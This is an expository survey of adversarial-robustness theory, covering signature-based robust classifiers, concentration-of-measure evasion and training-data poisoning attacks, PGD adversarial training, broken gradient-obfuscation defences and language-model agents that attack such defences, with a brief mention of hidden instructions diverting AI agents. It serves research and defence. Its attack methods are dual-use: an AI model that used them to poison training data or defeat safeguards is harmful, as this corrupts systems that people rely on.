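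The theorem also leaves open whether a different classifier for the same task could resist unlimited attackers. Human vision seems to be such a classifier for photographs. Other researchers had designed a task for which no polynomial-time learner can find a robust classifier, and Garg and colleagues respond by wrapping that task. Any classifier that such a learner produces for the wrapped task almost always fails against an unlimited attacker, but h′ still resists efficient attackers. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) describes the result as showing that no classifier resists unlimited attackers, but the corollary covers only classifiers that a polynomial-time learner can find.

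### When the classifier has to give a label

A car that reads traffic signs has to act at every sign, so an alarm may not be acceptable. Garg and colleagues therefore give another construction with two labels and no alarm. Each input contains an encoded random string x, an encoded verification key, and n copies of a short string σ. If the label is 1, σ is a valid signature on x, and if the label is 0, σ is a random string that fails verification. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy passes, and 0 otherwise.

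To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker has to spoil every copy. That takes at least n flips, and the budget is only e·n, so even an unlimited attacker can't do it. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker only has to make one copy valid, which requires forging a signature. An unlimited attacker can find a valid signature and write it over one copy with at most ℓ flips. Since half the inputs have the label 0, Theorem 14 gives an adversarial risk of at least ½ against unlimited attackers. Against polynomial-time attackers, the risk is negligible.

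The repeated signatures make the input very long. With n = 100,000 and 512-bit signatures, the input has 51.4 million bits, and the guarantee allows 5,000 flips, or about 0.01% of the bits. The construction also can't be applied to an existing task, such as reading road signs, because the label is whether the signature is valid. It still proves that the gap doesn't depend on alarms.

### Why a gap requires hard problems

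These constructions use a hardness assumption to produce a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers. By Theorem 18, some kind of computational hardness is unavoidable. Suppose polynomial-time attackers win with probability at most α, unlimited attackers win with probability at least β, and β − α is at least 1 over some polynomial. Suppose also that training, drawing examples and measuring the distance between inputs are all efficient. Then there is an efficient way to generate puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no polynomial-time program can solve with more than negligible probability. These puzzles are in NP, meaning their solutions are easy to check.

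The basic puzzle comes from the security game. The puzzle's maker trains a classifier, draws a test input and asks for a changed version, within the budget, that the classifier gets wrong. A standard translation turns this request into a logical formula, so finding such an input is the same as finding values that make the formula true.

If α is 3% and β is 60%, at least 60% of these puzzles have solutions, but an efficient program solves at most 3%. To widen the difference, the maker combines 1,000 puzzles into a batch and asks for solutions to at least 315 of them, or 31.5%, halfway between the two rates. About 600 or more have solutions, so the batch is almost certainly solvable. An efficient program solves at most 30 per batch on average, so it can reach 315 in fewer than one batch in ten. If the maker then requires success on many independent batches at once, the program's chance becomes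 negligible.

Proving such a gap without assumptions would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP. This holds for any classifier whose training and testing are efficient.

Theorem 18 produces a weaker kind of hardness than the signatures depend on. With a one-way function, someone can create a puzzle together with its solution by picking an input and computing the output. Here, the maker trains a classifier and draws an input without knowing any adversarial example, which would be the solution. Garg and colleagues left open whether a robustness gap could yield one-way functions or anything else useful for cryptography.

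### A model with no parameters

A model can also store less if it only has to be robust against efficient attackers. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) presents a task that requires a great many learned parameters for robustness against unlimited attackers but none for robustness against efficient ones.

The label is a random bit b, and each input contains b in two forms. One is b itself with a signature, stored in an error-correcting code. The other is b masked by a long string P, which is the same for every input and has to be learned from examples. A random list v selects some positions in P, and the masked bit is 0 if b plus the selected bits is even and 1 if it is odd. If P is 1011 and v is 1100, the selected bits are 1 and 0, so a label of 0 is stored as 1 and a label of 1 as 0. Without P, the masked bit is no better than a coin toss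 for predicting the label.

Against an efficient attacker, the classifier needs only the signed form. The attacker may change so much of the encoded string that more than one original message is possible. The classifier therefore uses a list-decodable code, whose decoder returns a short list of all messages that could have produced the changed string. The true bit and its signature are always on the list. The opposite bit can appear with a valid signature only if the attacker has forged one. The classifier picks the bit with the valid signature, so it gets the right label even after tampering and doesn't need an alarm. It also needs no training examples, because the checking program is the same whatever P is.

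An unlimited attacker forges a signature on the opposite bit and encodes the result. It then replaces a random half of the positions in the original code with those from the forged code. The mixture is equally close to both codes, so it doesn't reveal which was the original. Only the masked bit still reveals the label, and the classifier needs P to read it. Garg and colleagues prove that no learner whose model has at most half as many bits as P can keep its error below one third. If P has a million bits, a model with 500,000 bits of parameters is too small, although a model with no parameters can resist the efficient attacker. The inputs can be much shorter than P because each uses only a few of P's bits.

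The result does little to explain why practical neural networks are large. The paper shows a separation for particular tasks and cautions that it may not hold for others. Every input in this task also includes the correct answer with a signature, so a classifier that can check signatures has nothing to learn.

### Signatures as a limited supply

More recent work uses signatures without limiting how far an attacker may change an input. Gluch and colleagues let the attacker submit anything that the defender can't distinguish from a natural input. They also consider generative tasks, in which one question can have many valid answers.

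In one task, each input has a level ℓ and contains a proof that its maker knows ℓ different signatures. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals none of the signatures. A valid answer is a proof of knowing at least ℓ + √ℓ signatures. The signatures come only with examples of the task, and nobody can forge more. A model trained on K examples therefore can't answer inputs much above level K. This hardly matters on natural inputs, because nearly all of them have very low levels.

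The attacker exploits the limit by feeding the model its own answers, since each valid answer is a new input at a higher level. Each round raises the level ℓ by √ℓ, so getting from level 1 to level 1,000,000 takes about 2,000 rounds. At some point the attacker reaches an input that the model can't answer. Half of all natural inputs are encrypted, so the attacker encrypts this input too, and the defender can't see its unusual level.

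A defender who can draw about √K fresh examples after seeing the input can collect enough new signatures to answer it. Gluch and colleagues prove that this defender resists attackers who have seen on the order of K examples. Every fixed model trained on the order of K examples fails against attackers who have seen only about √K, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof requires several further assumptions, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. Like the earlier constructions, it requires a task designed around the cryptography.

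### Authentication and perception

An obvious objection is that signatures authenticate inputs but don't improve the classifier's perception. In the original construction, h is as easy to fool as before, and the new classifier just refuses to apply it to a changed image. Photographs of street scenes, spoken requests and questions typed into a chatbot normally arrive without signatures, so a system that rejected unsigned inputs would be useless for them.

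The fresh keys make the objection stronger. A valid signature shows only that the input hasn't changed since it was signed, and the attacker could be the signer. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the perturbation budget, which prevents the attacker from replacing the encoded key. A chatbot usually has no such budget, so an attacker can write a harmful request, generate a new key pair, sign the request and submit it.

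Garg and colleagues anticipated the objection that their task was ad hoc. They replied that they aimed to prove that a task with such a gap exists, and that no earlier work had given provable evidence that computational hardness could help robust learning. They suggested that natural tasks might have a similar gap, because the number of ways to change a long input is exponentially large, but they left open whether an unmodified task such as image classification has one.

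The reply successfully defends the theorem, but the suggestion about natural tasks is much weaker. A large number of possible changes doesn't make it hard to find one that fools the classifier. Gradient searches routinely fool image classifiers that have just as many possible inputs, and ordinary training, unlike the design of a signature scheme, does nothing to make such searches hard.

Signed inputs are realistic where the defender controls the source or has reason to trust it. Software companies sign updates, many mail servers sign outgoing messages, and some cameras sign photographs as they take them. A car's camera could sign each frame before sending it to the computer that interprets it. A company that runs an AI agent could sign its own instructions so the agent could distinguish them from text on a web page.

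Engineers in these settings would normally return to the simplest design, in which the classifier already has a trusted verification key. This gives the learner information beyond the examples, which is a drawback for learning theory but not a problem in practice. The design also needs no perturbation budget, because an efficient attacker can't produce any new input that passes the check, however much it differs from the original. The attacker can still replay an old input, such as yesterday's frame of an empty road, unless the signature also covers a time or a serial number.

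None of this helps when the attack happens before the signing. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, the camera will sign a picture that accurately shows the stickers. A spammer with a mail server can sign spam. Gluch and colleagues open their paper with the example of AI agents that read documents and web pages, where hidden instructions can divert them from their task. The owner of a malicious page can sign it as easily as anyone else, and the signature would show where the instructions came from but not whether the agent should follow them.

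An ordinary signature also becomes invalid after harmless edits, such as when a website compresses a signed photograph. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines signatures that remain valid after small changes to a message, where a rule chosen in advance determines what counts as small. Using them with a classifier would bring back part of the original problem. If the rule accepts 20 flipped bits and 20 flips can fool h, an attacker can make those flips without forging a signature. The classifier would have to recover the original image before labelling it, or be robust to every change that the signature allows.

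## When efficient attackers do as well as unlimited ones

The signature constructions put efficient attackers at a disadvantage, but only on tasks designed for the purpose. A year earlier, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had proved that the disadvantage mostly disappears on a broad family of simpler tasks. If the n coordinates of an input are independent and a classifier gets some constant share of inputs wrong, a polynomial-time attacker can change about √n coordinates of almost any input to produce one that the classifier gets wrong. For some classifiers, even an unlimited attacker needs about that many changes.

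A coordinate is one entry of the input, such as a bit or the brightness of a pixel. The coordinates are independent if knowing some of them gives no information about the others. Successive coin flips are independent, but the pixels in a photograph aren't, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

### Why an error is always nearby

The theorem builds on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set with more than a tiny share of the total probability.

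Suppose someone flips 10,000 fair coins. The number of heads averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. About 1% of all sequences have 4,883 heads or fewer, and 99% have 5,116 or fewer. Turning over at most 233 coins, or 2.3% of them, is therefore enough to move 99% of sequences into that 1%.

The same is true, up to a constant factor, of every set with a probability of 1%, including the irregular set of inputs that a neural network gets wrong. A random point's distance to the set is the smallest number of coordinates that must change to move the point into the set, so changing one coordinate changes this distance by at most 1. A quantity that depends on n independent coordinates, each of which can change it by at most 1, almost always stays within a few times √n of its average. Since the distance is zero for 1% of points, its average is at most a few times √n, and so is the distance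 from most points.

### Finding the error one coordinate at a time

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found an efficient way to choose which coordinates to change by adapting an attack on coin-tossing protocols. In such a protocol, n participants who don't trust one another each announce a message, and a fixed rule turns the messages into one random bit. Yael Kalai, Ilan Komargodski and Ran Raz had shown that an attacker who corrupts about √n participants while the protocol runs can make one result almost certain. Their attack took exponential time, and in general the attacker couldn't choose whether to push the result towards 0 or 1. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody treat each coordinate as a participant's message and set the bit to 1 if the classifier makes an error. Their attacker sees each coordinate before deciding whether to change it, so it can always push towards an error.

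The attacker goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it keeps the values it has already settled and estimates the chance of an error if all the later coordinates were random. To do this, it draws the later coordinates many times, queries the classifier on each result and compares the answers with the true labels. It then applies a threshold τ:

1. If some value of the current coordinate would raise the chance of an error by at least τ, the attacker uses the best such value.
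2. Otherwise, if the existing value would lower the chance by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with the best value available.
3. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the coordinate alone.

After the last coordinate, nothing random remains, so the chance of an error is either 0 or 1. Each coordinate that the attacker leaves alone moves the chance up or down by less than τ, with no downward trend. Over n coordinates, these moves mostly cancel, so their total is around τ√n. If τ is small enough, that total is less than the chance the attacker started with, so the chance almost always ends at 1 instead of falling to 0. The attacker makes at most about 1/τ changes, because each change raises the chance by at least τ on average and the chance can't rise above 1.

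For example, suppose a classifier takes 10,000 random bits as input and is wrong whenever more than half are 1, so its error rate is about 50%. Setting the first bit to 1 raises the chance of an error by about 0.4 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.1 points, the attacker sets roughly the first 165 bits to 1, which takes about 83 changes because half were already 1. The chance of an error is then about 95%, and the attacker needs only occasional changes after that to keep it high. The total number of changes is on the order of √n, or 100, where n is the number of bits.

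Detecting a gain of 0.1 points reliably takes about five million random draws. Testing both values of all 10,000 bits therefore takes around 10¹¹ queries, which a machine making a billion a second would finish in under two minutes. The attacker also needs the true label of every input it tries, which is easy to compute in this example but would be very expensive if people had to supply the labels. The running time in the proof is much longer because it grows with n¹², which for 10,000 coordinates is 10⁴⁸, far more than 2¹²⁸. The theorem therefore rules out an asymptotic guarantee for these tasks, but showing that an attack is practical at a given size requires a separate count like this one.

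Trying random inputs close to the original would be simpler, but it can fail. In the coin example, suppose a sequence has to lose 100 heads. Turning over 200 randomly chosen coins typically changes the number of heads by only about 14, and the chance of losing 100 is about one in a trillion. In a follow-up paper, *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) proved that an efficient attack that works on every large set of errors has to query inputs farther away than the one it finally submits. An attacker that queries only inputs it would be allowed to submit can stop at the first error. Every earlier answer is "no error", so it could have chosen all its queries in advance, and no efficient attack that chooses its queries in advance works on every large set of errors.

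### Making errors rarer

Let μ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and ρ the rate the attacker wants to reach. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove that the average number of changes is at most

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

With 10,000 coordinates and a target error rate of 99%, the formula gives about 920 changes if the classifier starts with an error rate of 50%. If it starts at 1%, the formula gives about 46,000 changes, more than the number of coordinates, so the theorem guarantees nothing. There must be more than about 212,000 coordinates for the theorem to guarantee that an attacker can raise the error rate from 1% to 99% without changing all of them.

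The trouble comes from measuring gains in percentage points. When the chance of an error starts at 1%, a series of small losses can easily reduce it to 0. To prevent this, the attacker has to use a threshold so low that the attack changes too many coordinates.

Etesami and colleagues solved this by measuring gains as ratios. Their attacker replaces a value if doing so can multiply the chance of an error by at least e^λ, or if keeping the value would divide that chance by at least e^λ. With λ = 0.03, it would act to raise the chance from 1% to about 1.03%. The attacker never lets the chance fall to 0 in a single step, because that loss is infinite when measured as a ratio.

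The number of changes follows from tracking the logarithm of the chance, which has to rise by ln(1/μ) to reach certainty. Each change adds at least λ, while the coordinates that the attacker leaves alone lower the logarithm by at most λ²/2 each on average. This gives

average number of changes ≤ ln(1/μ)/λ + nλ/2

With the best choice of λ, the right-hand side is √(2n · ln(1/μ)). For 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, that is about 304 changes. The same analysis shows that the attack needs at most about 607 changes in at least 99% of cases. These figures leave out small sampling errors. A real attacker must also give up if the chance becomes too small to estimate, but Etesami and colleagues prove that this rarely happens.

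Making the classifier more accurate hardly helps. Cutting its error rate by a factor of 10,000, to one input in a million, raises the average number of changes the attacker makes only from 304 to 526.

The attacker's running time does grow as errors become rarer, because the attacker has to see some errors to estimate how likely they are. The theorem covers any error rate that isn't negligible, but no feasible amount of sampling would reveal an error rate of 2⁻¹²⁸. Suppose a classifier is wrong only when the first 128 bits of its input match a hidden random string. An unlimited attacker can produce an error by changing about 64 bits, while an attacker who can only query the classifier must guess the string. Independent coordinates therefore don't rule out a computational guarantee if the defender can make ordinary errors that rare, but classifiers trained in the ordinary way make errors far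 more often.

The theorem also doesn't rule out an advantage for unlimited attackers at smaller perturbation budgets. For a particular classifier, an unlimited attacker might need only 20 changes where this attack needs 300.

### Corrupting the training data

The same method works on training data, where independence is a much more plausible assumption. Each coordinate is now a whole training example, and learning theory normally assumes that examples are drawn independently from one source. This assumption still allows the pixels within a photograph to depend on each other in any way.

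The attacker picks a bad outcome that it can check efficiently, such as the trained classifier mislabelling a particular photograph. Suppose this outcome has probability μ without an attack, because some random training sets happen to be misleading. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove that an efficient attacker can make it almost certain by replacing about √m of the m training examples. The formula for the number of replacements is the same as before, with m in place of n. With the improved bound of Etesami and colleagues, raising the probability from 1% to near certainty takes about 3,000 replacements in a million examples, or 0.3%.

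Every replacement is a possible example with a correct label, so checking the labels would not expose the attack. The attacker can also make these replacements as the data arrives, without knowing which examples come later. Earlier attacks of this kind either took exponential time or had to replace a constant fraction of the data.

These theorems are compatible with learning methods that tolerate some corrupted data. Those methods typically limit the classifier's overall error, which can stay low even when the classifier gets one chosen photograph wrong. The attack also requires a failure that already happens sometimes, even if only once in a thousand training runs.

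The attack is hard to carry out in practice because it requires so much computation. To estimate the effect of one replacement, the attacker has to repeatedly fill in the rest of the training set at random and train a classifier on the result. With a million examples, even one training run per example would mean a million runs, which is infeasible for a large model.

### Why signed inputs escape

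The signature construction seems to contradict these results. The attack described here should succeed with the earlier example's 2% error rate and 5,000-bit budget, yet Garg and colleagues prove that an efficient attacker can't raise the error rate noticeably above 2%.

The parts of a signed input depend on each other, since the signature has to match both the image and the key. An attacker might change a bit of the image, then try to estimate the chance of an error by redrawing the rest of the input. If it draws every remaining bit independently, the signature is random and the classifier raises an alarm. If it runs the sampling program instead, the program creates a new key and signs the changed image. The classifier may well mislabel this input, but the new key has a different encoding. For a code to correct errors in 5% of 100,000 bits, any two encodings must differ in more than 10,000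 positions, so the new input differs from the original in far more bits than the attacker is allowed to change.

Etesami and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for dependent coordinates, but it has the same limitation. It assumes that the later coordinates are redrawn to fit after each change. This suits a process still under way, such as a language model writing a text, where overriding one word affects all the words that follow. But an evasion attacker starts with a finished input, so every redrawn coordinate that differs from the original counts as a change. If secure signatures exist, no theorem can remove this limitation for all dependent inputs, because the signature construction would be a counterexample.

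The papers also define an error differently. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody compare the classifier's output with the true label of the changed input rather than that of the original. This difference matters when the coordinates are independent. If each of two labels is correct for half of all inputs, then by concentration of measure, changing a few times √n coordinates can alter the true label of almost any input. A classifier that was always right would then lose the security game, but it would make no errors by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's definition. They add that their method can also change the classifier's own answer, whatever the true label is.

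### Other distances and natural data

Under Hamming distance, turning a pixel from black to white counts the same as making it slightly lighter. Garg and colleagues point out that the 2018 theorem does not cover limits that let the attacker change every pixel slightly, which are common in image research.

Etesami and colleagues extended the attack to some other distances. One gives each coordinate its own weight. Another is the sum of the sizes of the changes, for inputs whose coordinates are independent draws from a bell curve. For the second, they represent each coordinate by n bits, because the number of 1s in a random string of bits approximately follows a bell curve. The attacker translates the input into bits, runs the original attack on them and translates the result back.

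For ordinary straight-line distance, their result is weaker. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the attack finds errors at a distance of about n^(1/4), or 10 when n is 10,000, while the distance to the nearest error typically doesn't grow with n. Their proof therefore leaves open whether an efficient attacker can match an unlimited one by this measure. They prove a similar result for random points on a high-dimensional sphere. The coordinates of these points aren't independent, so some kinds of dependence don't protect the classifier.

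None of these theorems covers natural photographs or speech, and Etesami and colleagues say their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for such data. Photographs also seem to behave differently from independent coordinates. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388. If the numbers were independent and a fair share of photographs showed dogs, a few times 388 well-chosen changes would turn almost any photograph into a picture of a dog, but people's judgements of real photographs are much more stable than that.

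The proof that errors are easy to find therefore doesn't carry over to photographs, nor does any proof that they are hard to find. Researchers have learned how difficult it is mostly by running attacks, and the most successful attacks on images follow the classifier's gradients rather than sampling random continuations.

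## Guarantees against gradient-based attackers

Computing a classifier's gradient takes only a few times as long as classifying an image, so an attacker can follow the gradient for thousands of steps on one graphics processor. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed resistance to all gradient-based attackers as a security guarantee.

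### Training on the worst input

The proposal starts from the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it small after an attacker has changed every image as harmfully as the perturbation budget allows:

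min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change, S is the set of allowed changes, and E is the average over images and their labels. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount ε. This limits the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

If the inner maximum really is small for an image, no allowed change fools the network on it, however much the attacker computes. But nobody knows how to compute that maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

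xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The sign keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. The trainer runs this attack on each training image and adjusts θ to classify the result correctly. With seven attack steps per image, training takes about eight times as long as usual.

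Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The networks labelled these shares of the test images correctly:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel value | 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
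| One gradient step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

A single gradient step reduced an ordinarily trained MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so the improvement was very large. In the security game, however, the CIFAR-10 network has an adversarial risk of at least 54.2%, because an attack that anyone can run succeeds that often. The proposed guarantee is that other gradient-based attackers will do little better than PGD.

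### Many starting points, similar results

The main evidence for this came from restarting PGD at about 100,000 random points around individual images. The loss levelled off quickly in each run and ended at a similar value, with no extreme outliers. The end points were far apart, and the directions to them from the original image were almost at right angles to each other, so the attack was finding many different local maxima of the loss.

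Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attacker, meaning one who uses only gradients of the loss, would find local maxima with much higher loss than those PGD finds. A network trained against PGD would then resist every first-order attacker. They accepted that an isolated, much higher maximum might exist, but thought gradient methods would have trouble finding it.

Their accuracy figures support this less clearly. On MNIST, the network's accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40 steps, 90.4% against 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. Even if the peaks are of similar height, a small difference can decide whether a borderline image gets the wrong label. Since each stronger version of the attack found more errors, 89.3% is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against first-order attackers.

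Mądry and colleagues (2018) also publicly challenged outsiders to attack their networks. By the time of the conference version, they had received about fifteen attempts on the MNIST network. The most successful, made without access to the network's parameters, left it with roughly 93% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, nobody had beaten their own attack without parameter access, which left the network with 64% accuracy.

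### The comparison with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues loosely compare their approach to cryptography, writing that limiting the attacker's computing power "should be reminiscent" of the polynomial-time attacker. They chose a limit based on gradients because researchers understood little about the computational complexity of machine-learning problems, but nearly everyone in the field solved them with gradient methods. They call the resulting class "in some sense, universal for the current practice of deep learning". That claim concerns the methods used in 2017, whereas the polynomial-time class also includes methods nobody has invented yet.

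The wording of the guarantee differs between versions of the abstract. The 2017 version refers to "a concrete, general guarantee", the conference version to protection against "a well-defined class of adversaries", and another online version to protection against "any adversary". The broadest wording fits the training objective, because if the inner maximum were truly small, no attacker within the budget could succeed. The narrower conference wording fits the experiments much better, because PGD can only establish a lower bound on that maximum, given by the highest loss it finds.

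Like other trained classifiers, these networks fail three of the four conditions for confidence in a cryptographic guarantee, because they have no separate hard problem, no reduction and no parameter that works like key length. Larger networks resisted PGD on more images, but the computation needed to attack a network grows only in proportion to the computation needed to run it. Training with a larger ε aims for robustness to larger perturbations but doesn't make the remaining errors harder to find. The networks could meet only the fourth condition, long public scrutiny, and that would take time.

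### Hard for gradients, easy for algebra

Even a proof that gradient methods fail at a task would not show that the task is hard. The standard example is a parity function, which labels a string of n bits "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s in a hidden subset of positions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks to predict these labels from random examples. The networks were large enough to represent the function, but training got worse as n grew. At around n = 30, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

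The gradient contains almost no information about which subset is hidden. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and the labels for any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so matching one parity function gives no clue about any other. With the labels written as +1 and −1, and for a standard measure of loss, the only part of the gradient that depends on the hidden function is its correlation with the network's sensitivity to its own parameters. If the average squared size of that sensitivity is at most G², the squared correlations with all 2ⁿ functions add up to at most G². The average share is therefore tiny:

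average squared difference between gradients ≤ G²/2ⁿ

For n = 100, the gradient for one hidden function typically differs from the average gradient over all of them by at most about a quadrillionth of G. A trainer estimating gradients from random examples would need on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ examples to detect this difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the bound for every network architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same obstacle for any method that relies on averages over the data. If each average is accurate only to within 0.001, one query can test about a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets.

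Yet simple algebra finds the subset. Let vᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. With three positions, suppose the inputs 110, 011 and 001 have the labels odd, odd and even. Then v₁ + v₂ is odd, v₂ + v₃ is odd and v₃ is even. So v₃ = 0, v₂ = 1 and v₁ = 0, and the subset contains only the second position. Gaussian elimination, a routine method for solving such equations, does this for any n in about n³ steps, and n + 10 examples are enough about 99.9% of the time. For n = 100, this takes 110 examples and about a million single-bit operations, which a laptop does in a small fraction of a second.

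A strong guarantee against first-order attackers can fail against an attacker who reads the code. Suppose a classifier misclassifies exactly one 100-bit input, the only one that passes 100 randomly chosen parity checks in its code. If it behaves identically on every other input, its outputs and gradients there don't help locate the bad input, so a first-order attacker can only guess among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. But an attacker who reads the code can find it immediately by solving the 100 parity equations.

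Flipping a small random share of the labels makes Gaussian elimination fail, because errors in some equations spread to the others. *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) describes this noisy version as widely conjectured to be hard, even for quantum computers, and as a basis for cryptographic systems. Standard gradient training fails on both versions, so a defender can't tell from its failure whether the problem is nearly trivial or hard enough for cryptography.

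It is also hard to define exactly what counts as a gradient method. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient training can learn parities in polynomial time if it uses small enough batches of examples and a carefully prepared network. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain that such contrived networks can carry out Gaussian elimination. They prove that when a standard method trains a standard network with one hidden layer and random starting values, the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the number of input bits the parity depends on. Their proof covers every fixed parity function above a minimum size, while the earlier bounds concern a randomly chosen or worst-case one. A guarantee against gradient-based attackers would need to be just as specific about the procedures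 it covers.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many published defences made errors hard to find by gradient search but still easy to find by other means. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to work against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

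One of the seven defenses replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of bits, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real classifier forwards but treated each sudden jump as a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. This approximation was good enough to guide the attack. At the perturbation budget where the designers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%. For a version that added adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone.

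Another defence resized each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had said that an attack accounting for many possible resizings was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

They concluded that researchers should not artificially limit an attacker's computing power, for instance to a few thousand steps. They don't consider one network more robust than another just because it takes ten seconds to fool instead of one. Cryptographers would probably agree, since a tenfold increase in attack time corresponds to just over three bits of key length.

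Two years later, nearly all new defences came with tests against attacks tailored to them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and still defeated every one. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the others to zero, to deliberately destroy the gradient. Tiny changes to the image switched different values on and off, so the loss changed abruptly. The researchers smoothed out these jumps by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. The defence's designers had claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for the basic network and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues' attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%.

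Another of the thirteen defences checked whether random noise changed a classifier's scores suspiciously, and its designers reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues searched for an image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, rather than for any image that got a wrong label. After they also allowed for the noise, every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught none. A third defence combined three networks in a complicated way, but a few thousand random perturbations, chosen without gradients, brought its accuracy on MNIST below 50%.

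Most of these attacks needed only outputs and gradients, which they collected at more points or used to optimise a better-chosen objective. The defences had therefore never been secure against all first-order attackers, only against the few first-order attacks that their designers tried.

Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient, such as random search succeeding where gradient search fails, or an attack failing even with an unlimited perturbation budget. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case. Researchers also kept finding hidden gradients. In 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues found them in a new defence that combined many versions of an image, and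 cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 62% to 11% or less.

### Letting language models run the tests

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. Serious testing was therefore slow and depended on a few experts. Language models have begun to change that. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on both of the studies above, attacked a defence called AI-Guardian using his own ideas and code written entirely by GPT-4. The defence's robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%.

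In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could break defences against adversarial examples without human help. Their agent broke 75% of the defences presented as clean exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. Another agent, built on a stronger model, broke 21% of the latter group. The agents used models from early 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what later ones can do. If such agents become reliable, designers will be able to run a demanding adaptive test on a defence before publishing it, and will have less excuse for reporting only that PGD failed to break it.

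### What adversarial training has kept

Adversarial training is the main exception to this record. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate Mądry and colleagues' claims about it, and they list its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 as 47%. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. It reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group to about 44% and that of an MNIST network to 88.5%. Years of better attacks had therefore removed only a few percentage points of accuracy.

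RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same budget of 8, using larger networks and much more synthetic training data. They predicted that further scaling would bring slow gains and level off near 90%. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the changes made the original label wrong. The budget is therefore slightly too large at this image size, and no classifier could score 100%.

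The network's robustness depends heavily on how the attack model measures changes to an image. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 moves the image about 443 units in straight-line distance, and so does turning a single black pixel white. Training under the ℓ∞ limit prepares the network for the first kind of change but never includes the second.

Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST network, which had inspired confidence in gradient-based testing, also resisted large changes measured by straight-line distance. In 2018, Schott and colleagues attacked it with a method that uses only the network's final label, and they found misclassified images much closer to the originals. In a later revision, Mądry and colleagues agreed that PGD had greatly overestimated this resistance. They suspected that some of the network's filters acted as thresholds and hid the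 gradient. The network's robustness under the original ℓ∞ limit held up.

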